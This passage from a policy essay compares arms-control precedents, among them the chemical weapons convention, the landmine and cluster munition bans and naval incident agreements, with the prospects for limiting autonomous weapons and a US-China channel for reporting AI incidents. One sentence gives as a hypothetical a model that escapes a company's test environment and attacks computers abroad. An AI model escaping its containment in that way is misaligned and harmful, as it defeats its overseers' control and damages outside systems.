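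For **chemical weapons**, governments accepted far more intrusion. Each of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare its stocks and relevant factories, and an international organisation in The Hague sends inspectors. Many of the ingredients have civilian uses, so the treaty counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use. Three lists set how closely inspectors watch particular chemicals, from nerve agents with almost no civilian use to bulk industrial products. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all.

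The treaty was weakest at catching what states did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, yet international investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on towns. In 2018, months after inspectors had confirmed that Russia's declared stocks were destroyed, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, and Britain blamed Moscow. Laboratories could identify the chemicals from samples. Any member may also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but this right is of little use if governments are afraid to use it, and none used it in the treaty's first 25 years.

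### The withdrawals from the mine ban

Landmines and cluster munitions were ordinary weapons that armies valued, and many states agreed to ban them even though the United States, Russia and China did not join. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, and its members have destroyed over 50 million stored mines.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine severely strained this treaty. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, note that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all cited security when they announced that they were leaving. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, so the first five were out by the end of February 2026. But a state at war must remain a member until the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, which the text does not provide for. In March 2025, Lithuania also became the first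 country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

All six countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across occupied Ukraine. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in. The six are a small share of the treaty's members, but the treaty mattered most for them because they were the most likely to need mines. A ban that a state's enemy has not accepted seems to hold well in peacetime but poorly when an invasion looks possible. The treaty has a clause meant to keep a state bound during a war, but it did not stop Ukraine from suspending the treaty.

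### Which precedent do autonomous weapons resemble?

Autonomous weapons have more military value than blinding lasers did. Armies had other ways to do a laser's job, but a drone that can pick its own target can still attack when its signal is jammed. Ukraine reportedly already uses thousands of AI-guided Hornet drones, so it may soon be too late to ban such weapons before anyone depends on them. Landmines are a closer comparison, because they are cheap and suit an army that is short of soldiers, and states under threat have shown that they want them back.

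The parts of an autonomous weapon are as hard to police as a biological laboratory, because cameras, small computers and recognition software have many civilian uses. A treaty can still define what is banned, as the chemical treaty does, by prohibiting a purpose instead of a substance. But a purpose is hard to prove. Investigators could test soil in a Syrian town for sarin, but after a drone strike they may find only fragments of a computer that could have served either a pilot or a targeting program.

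Software also makes disarmament easy to reverse. A state that has burned its nerve agent would need factories, chemicals and time to replace it, but an army that deleted its targeting software in front of inspectors could restore it from a hidden copy within hours.

The landmine treaty contains one close parallel to a human-decision rule for drones. The Claymore, a mine that fires steel balls in one direction, can go off when someone touches a tripwire or when a soldier presses a switch. The treaty allows only the switch, so the same mine is legal or illegal depending on whether a person decides to fire it. Members that kept Claymores promise to follow this rule, and they rely on orders and training to keep that promise. States have therefore already accepted a rule of this kind without inspections. But few battles depend on whether a Claymore has a tripwire, so commanders have little reason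 to cheat.

The record is unpromising for limits on autonomous weapons as a whole, because armies want these weapons, as they want mines, and inspectors would struggle to check compliance, as they do with biological weapons. A narrower rule can have a better precedent. The promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions closely resembles the ban on blinding lasers, because no government has said it wants to do what the rule forbids.

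### A treaty without the great powers

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that after the Geneva conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations, the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Løvold argues that governments serious about the problem must now pursue rules elsewhere.

They could copy the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munitions treaty. In 2007 a group of states gave up on the CCW and began their own talks. Wan and colleagues describe four differences from the CCW:

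- states committed themselves to a shared goal before they started negotiating
- they set a two-year deadline
- they could vote, so no single state had a veto
- campaign groups took part alongside governments.

By Wan and colleagues' count, 111 states have joined the result.

A similar group for autonomous weapons could draw on the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted, though some of those have agreed only to negotiate. It could also use an existing timetable. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other states for 25 days of negotiations during 2027, in three sessions, with a draft ready for that year's CCW meeting. The seven states wrote the proposal for the CCW, but they could hold the same 25 days of talks outside it. Blanchard and Goussac recommend that states start from the text that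 the CCW experts have already drafted, whichever forum they choose.

Governments care about which forum makes the rules. In confidential interviews with Blanchard and Goussac, some officials were deeply sceptical of rules made outside the United Nations, and they may find the UN General Assembly more acceptable than a conference organised by a few willing states. The Assembly can also adopt a treaty without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. Other officials argued that a majority vote can create a false impression of agreement, and that a text no state opposes carries more weight.

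The main objection is that the treaty would not bind the states that build most of the weapons. Many of the officials thought that support from countries such as China, India, Russia and the United States was essential. Some disagreed, partly because they thought the great powers had a poor record of obeying the laws of war and should not have an outsized say in writing new ones. The mine ban gives their view some support, because it suggests that willing states can agree on a strict treaty when unwilling states are not there to weaken it. During those negotiations, the United States withdrew the changes it had wanted, which allowed the other states to adopt the treaty.

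Such a treaty can also affect countries outside it, because disapproval of the weapons can make them harder to sell. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, Textron, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, after orders had dried up and some investors had begun to avoid such companies. But when Ukraine was fighting a major war in 2023, the United States still sent it cluster munitions from its stocks.

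Disapproval would probably be less effective against autonomous weapons than against cluster bombs, which come from factories with investors and a recognisable product. A targeting program may come from a small company that also sells navigation software. A treaty could still require members to stop exporting such programs, and could make allied armies hesitate to use them on a member's territory. It would also give members a legal reason to ask suppliers for proof of what a drone can do.

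A new treaty's success would depend heavily on attracting a few countries that make or own these weapons. Blanchard and Goussac note that Britain's decision to support the cluster munitions treaty helped to win over other states with stockpiles. Support from Britain, Turkey or South Korea would be similarly valuable this time, but all three reportedly resist a new binding law. Without at least one such country, the treaty would consist largely of promises by states to give up weapons they don't have. The countries on Russia's border that left the mine ban are also unlikely to join a new treaty soon.

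Timing is another difficulty. The officials whom Blanchard and Goussac interviewed in 2025 disagreed about when to act, but nearly all thought it wrong to choose a new path before the CCW experts' mandate ended in 2026. The experts now have a new mandate until the end of 2028, so reluctant governments can make the same argument for two more years. Some of the officials expected a binding treaty to take another decade.

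Others believed that states would act only after a shocking and well-documented incident. Israel's use of cluster munitions in 2006 left unexploded bombs across southern Lebanon and gave the Oslo Process much of its urgency. The deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia have not had that effect. A cluster bomb leaves hundreds of identifiable pieces in people's fields, but after a drone attack the public may never learn whether software chose the target.

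### Smaller steps

Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that a "ban or bust" debate leads people to overlook other options, such as political declarations or shared guidance on how existing law applies. These could influence armies now and make a treaty easier to reach later. Such steps can also include the United States and China, which would almost certainly not join a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

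The most advanced example is a channel between the US and China for AI incidents. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it comes with a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both in a short item, *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. But by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

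It is also unclear which incidents would count. A model that escaped from a company's test environment and attacked computers abroad clearly would. A drone that fired on a patrol boat by mistake might instead fall under a separate memorandum from the same summit, still being planned, on crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's statement about the memorandum gave few details.

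In the case of the patrol boat, a call could help a great deal. The drone's owner could say that the software had failed, order its other drones back to port, and ask the other side not to retaliate. But this only works if people still control the pace of events, and two automated forces could exchange fire many times before an official picked up the phone. The other side also has to take the call. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if the other government answered, it might not believe the explanation, since a software failure would be a convenient excuse for a deliberate attack.

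Agreed rules of behaviour could prevent some incidents. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies, whose ships had been colliding and aiming guns at each other, agreed to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks. Officers met every year to review complaints. The navies needed no inspectors, because each crew could see whether the other ship had obeyed. States could write similar rules for armed uncrewed boats and aircraft, such as a minimum distance from another country's vessels. It is much easier to check where a drone goes than who controls it.

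**Data exchanges** would give each side a better idea of what the other has. One model is the Vienna Document, under which European states, the United States and Canada agreed to tell each other about their forces and large exercises. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border. Russia's failure to answer was a warning, but the exchange could not prevent the invasion, which began less than two weeks later.

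For military AI, states could start by sharing information that reveals little about how to defeat a weapon: which types can attack without a person's approval, what limits on time and area apply, who must authorise their use, and what kinds of accident have occurred. The United States already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons and could invite China to publish an equivalent. Nobody could be sure the information was complete. But a government that gave false information would risk exposure by a defector, a captured drone or a rival's spies, and could no longer claim it had misunderstood the rules.

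A state can also act first and invite others to follow. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service without negotiating a treaty, but there were no inspections, and the United States later complained that Russia had not finished its cuts. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Khotcholava, 2026) reexamines such one-sided measures as a way to reduce nuclear risks while governments find it hard to cooperate.

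The equivalent for autonomous weapons might be voluntary proof of compliance. An army could fit sealed glass-box recorders to one class of large drone and offer to show that a person had approved each attack. This would give it a defence against false accusations and put some pressure on its rivals to do the same. But the army would choose which weapons to include, and could leave out its most autonomous ones. The proof would be most useful if the army committed in advance to covering every drone of a certain size.

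An even simpler step would be to write down what leaders have already agreed verbally. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the agreement on CNBC on 20 November. One sentence in a joint statement, like the one on nuclear weapons, would at least let other governments quote it to both presidents.

Some officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed would not accept a modest result, and one rejected in advance any ban on autonomous weapons that do not exist. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that these officials may fear that governments with little ambition would sign a weak declaration and say they had done their duty. The history of landmines suggests that a weak result can also prompt governments to seek a stronger one. In May 1996 the members of the CCW agreed on new mine rules that still allowed most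 anti-personnel mines. Canada and other dissatisfied governments began organising a complete ban that October, and 14 months later they had a treaty ready to sign.
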